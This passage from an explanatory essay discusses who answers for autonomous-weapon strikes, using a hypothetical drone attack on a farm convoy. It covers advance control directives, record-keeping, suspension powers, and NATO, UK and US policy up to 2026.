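These forms of responsibility don't always apply together, even when no autonomous weapon is involved. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. US investigators concluded that some personnel had violated the law of armed conflict but had not committed a war crime, because they hadn't intended to hit a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative or disciplinary measures, and none faced criminal charges. The military paid $6,000 for each person killed, as condolence and not as legal compensation.

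In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed that states be required to pay for serious violations of IHL involving autonomous weapons, even if no individual had committed a crime. This would give many victims a claim and give governments a financial reason to buy more reliable weapons. It would not punish anyone, and the farmers' families would still have to show that a violation had occurred unless the scheme also covered lawful accidents.

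| Form of responsibility | What it requires | Result for the first convoy |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal liability | Usually intent or knowledge, sometimes recklessness | None, because nobody knew of the error |
| Command responsibility | A crime by a subordinate that the commander should have prevented or punished | None, because no subordinate committed a crime |
| Military discipline | A breach of orders or duty, which may include negligence | None if everyone followed the approved procedure with care |
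| State responsibility | A violation of international law by the state | The strike is the state's act, but lawyers would dispute whether it was a violation |

### Can someone accept responsibility beforehand?

The remaining reply is to settle who is responsible before the mission. Kate Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) develops a version of this, borrowing from medicine, where a patient can write an *advance care directive* stating which treatments to give or withhold if they later can't decide. Devitt proposes that commanders write an *advance control directive*, in which they authorise an autonomous system's actions in circumstances they have thought through beforehand. She has in mind operations too fast for a person to follow or too slow for anyone to concentrate throughout.

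For the convoy, a directive might specify the road, the two-hour window, the type of target and how certain the drones must be before they attack. It might also order them to hold fire if they detect civilians, and state the error rate the colonel accepted and the evidence for it. Investigators would then know what the colonel decided, and the colonel couldn't claim that the drones had chosen to attack vehicles on their own.

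But the directive wouldn't mention irrigation pipes, because nobody had thought of them. The medical comparison is weakest here, because a doctor at the bedside can see whether the illness is the one the patient had in mind, and can ask relatives if it isn't. Nobody can make these checks for the drones unless a person is still in contact with them.

An advance directive may also put blame on someone who had little choice. A junior officer might sign because a superior expects it, with no access to the test results and no power to change the software. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a failure as a car's crumple zone absorbs an impact. Assigning responsibility in advance is fair only if the person can obtain the evidence, change the limits and refuse to sign.

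These replies leave a smaller gap than Sparrow claimed. Somebody can answer for the convoy, and a government can pay compensation if it agrees to. Nobody can be convicted, but that alone isn't an injustice, since there may also be nobody to convict when a sound tyre bursts on an army lorry and the lorry kills a pedestrian.

It is hard to decide what counts as unforeseen. Nobody predicted that the drones would confuse pipes with guns, but everyone involved knew that neural networks sometimes make unexpected mistakes. If the reviewer had no good evidence about how the drones behaved on roads used by farmers, then approving them for such roads may have been careless, even though the colonel followed the approval exactly. In that case, the responsibility lies mainly with the people who decided the tests were good enough.

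### Dividing blame within a team

Walker-Munro and Assaad's legal analysis concerns teams in which a person and a machine exchange information. They suggest assessing blame by asking what the person knew, whether there were suitable alternatives, and how free the person was to choose one. The answers vary with the situation. For example, an officer at a desk usually has more freedom than a soldier under fire.

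The test gives a different result for the original convoy than for the armed drones. The pilot is less to blame for having relied on the drones' false assessment, but might have been able to look at the vehicles before attacking. Whether there was time to do so could decide the case.

The other two examples shift blame towards and away from the person who used force. In one, a destroyer's automated defences correctly assess an approaching aircraft as harmless, but the captain disagrees and shoots down an allied fighter. The captain had the right information and the obvious alternative of waiting. In the other, an enemy has hacked a patrol's armed robot so that it displays false threats, and a soldier who trusts it kills a comrade. The soldier had little chance to know the truth, so an investigation would also have to examine whoever was meant to secure the software.

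A person was involved in the decision in all three cases, and all three went wrong. Walker-Munro and Assaad conclude that a human presence is no safeguard against failure, and that human-machine teams may create overlapping chains of criminal and civil responsibility. They also discuss how far a team might be liable. A court would still have to decide which people or organisations are liable, because it can't imprison a team or collect damages from a robot.

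Victims can sometimes receive compensation under civil law even when no one is punished under criminal law, because negligence claims require a breach of a duty of care rather than intent, and the standard of proof is lower. In war, however, legal immunities often prevent foreign victims from suing the armed forces that harmed them.

### Records that reconstruct a decision

Investigators can divide blame only if they can find out what the machine displayed, what the person did about it and who had set the limits. The same eleven deaths could point to quite different people, depending on the records:

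| What the records show | Who has to explain it |
|---|---|
| The tests included no farm vehicles | The reviewer and the test team |
| The colonel had extended the area beyond the reviewer's conditions | The colonel |
| The supplier had changed the software after the review | The supplier and the officer who accepted the update |
| An operator saw people on the trailers and had time to stop the attack | The operator |
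| Another unit had reported the same error a month earlier | The headquarters that received the report |

Such findings require a record of the sensor data, the exact versions of the software and the legal rules, the orders in force, the options the system rejected, and every human input with its time. The record should also include what was on the operator's screen. An "approved" log entry looks the same whether the officer studied the target for ten minutes or pressed the button after two seconds.

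Builders have to plan for the loss of the machine as well. A drone that explodes on its target destroys its own memory, so it must transmit the record first, and jamming may prevent that. A force can require the drone to delay its attack until the record has gone through, or accept that some attacks will be harder to investigate. The unit under investigation also shouldn't hold the only copy.

Even a full record can include the picture that the software classified as a gun without showing why the network did so. To find out, investigators may need to run the same software on altered pictures, for example with the tarpaulins removed, so the force has to keep a working copy of each version it has used.

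### Withdrawing authority and investigating

After the convoy strike, the colonel can recall the drones on that road, but other units may be flying the same software. Someone needs the power to suspend every copy at once, as aviation authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. That person should be outside the mission's chain of command, because a commander who needs the drones has a reason to delay. There also needs to be a safe fallback for suspended drones, such as returning to base, and a rule for who may lift the suspension.

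The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) affects who holds this power in the United States. It requires AI systems for national security to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor and correct a system. It also orders agencies to ensure that companies cannot, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or materially change an AI system that US personnel rely on. A supplier that discovers the fault with farm trailers could therefore warn the military but not switch off the drones on its own, so the force needs an official who can act quickly on such a warning.

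People must speak openly about their mistakes if an investigation is to stop an error from happening again, but they have good reason to stay silent if they could be punished for what they say. The UK's Defence Accident Investigation Branch carries out "no-blame" safety investigations, and the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) says these may cover accidents involving AI. If police or disciplinary investigators also become involved, both teams need the machine's records, but the safety team should keep its confidential interviews separate from the other investigation.

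A workable procedure would set out in advance who opens an investigation, how quickly the unit must secure the records, who can suspend the system and when the victims' families receive an answer. A no-blame inquiry alone is not enough for a possible war crime or a death to which human rights law applies, because the state may have a duty to investigate who was responsible.

### How NATO, the UK and the US word these duties

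| | Law | Responsibility | What follows in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO | "Lawfulness" is one of six principles and covers national and international law | "Clear human responsibility shall apply" | Members apply the principles through their own forces, with help from a NATO review board |
| United Kingdom | Law is a separate requirement, outside the five ethical principles | Human responsibility must be clear, with defined means of control | Legal reviews, and an accountable officer for AI ethics in each major defence organisation |
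| United States | People who authorise or operate the weapons must follow the law of war | Personnel remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI | Senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding |

NATO also applies its six AI principles to autonomous systems, and its Data and AI Review Board is working on how to put them into practice. The principle on responsibility sets a standard of "appropriate levels of judgment and care", a phrase that also appears in the AI principles the US defence department adopted in 2020. NATO's members keep the power to discipline their own soldiers, so a Danish colonel and an American one could face different consequences under the same principle.

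The UK Ministry of Defence names the responsibility gap as a risk of delegating decisions to AI. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but this can mean setting the system's limits beforehand. The ministry gives the example of a ship's defensive system, which may have to open fire on hypersonic missiles faster than a person could react. The accountable officer for AI ethics is responsible for implementing the policy across an organisation, and may not be the person who answers for a particular strike.

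The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security points out that this phrase has no formal definition. In 2016 American diplomats said it was deliberately vague because the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances.

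The directive also leaves gaps in accountability. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that officials can waive its reviews and that it doesn't apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. A review can make officials answer to their superiors while leaving Congress and the public unable to judge whether the review was done well.

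None of the three sets of rules requires a person to approve each attack. The convoy drones could plausibly satisfy all of them, with a reviewed design, a named colonel and limits on place and time. The rules would identify people to question after the strike, but they don't specify what consequences those people should face or what the families should receive.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the first time the directive has had a fixed revision cycle. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, and Oliverio's article of 16 September still cited the 2023 version.

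The memorandum's section on accountability makes commanders and heads of agencies responsible "at every level of command". But the obligations it lists concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, and the privacy and civil liberties of Americans. It adds no duty to answer for civilian deaths in war and gives nobody a right to sue the government. Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, observe that it places accountability for AI in the military chain of command and not with outside regulators. This makes it clear who gives the orders, but means the organisation conducting a strike also largely judges the people who authorised it.

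British policy seems to have changed less. The ministry's main directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, reached version 1.1 on 13 November 2024. An article written after September 2025 for The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, still cited that version and summarised the directive's standard as "appropriate human oversight".

The US Senate's draft defence bill for 2027, which includes a provision on human authority over lethal force, would go furthest in turning accountability into design requirements. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Armed Services Committee's text would require records of the data and logic used to select targets, ways for an operator to intervene or stop an attack, and fail-safes for manual control. The House version defers more to the Pentagon. In late October, the Center for American Progress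 was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to include strong safeguards in the bill.

The Senate text would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the convoy strike were recorded there, and commanders had to consult the repository before each mission, the next colonel could not credibly call the same mistake unforeseen. Someone would have to make sure the records were accurate, though. The Pentagon's operational testing office, which the bill would make responsible for checking that these systems work in realistic conditions, faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.
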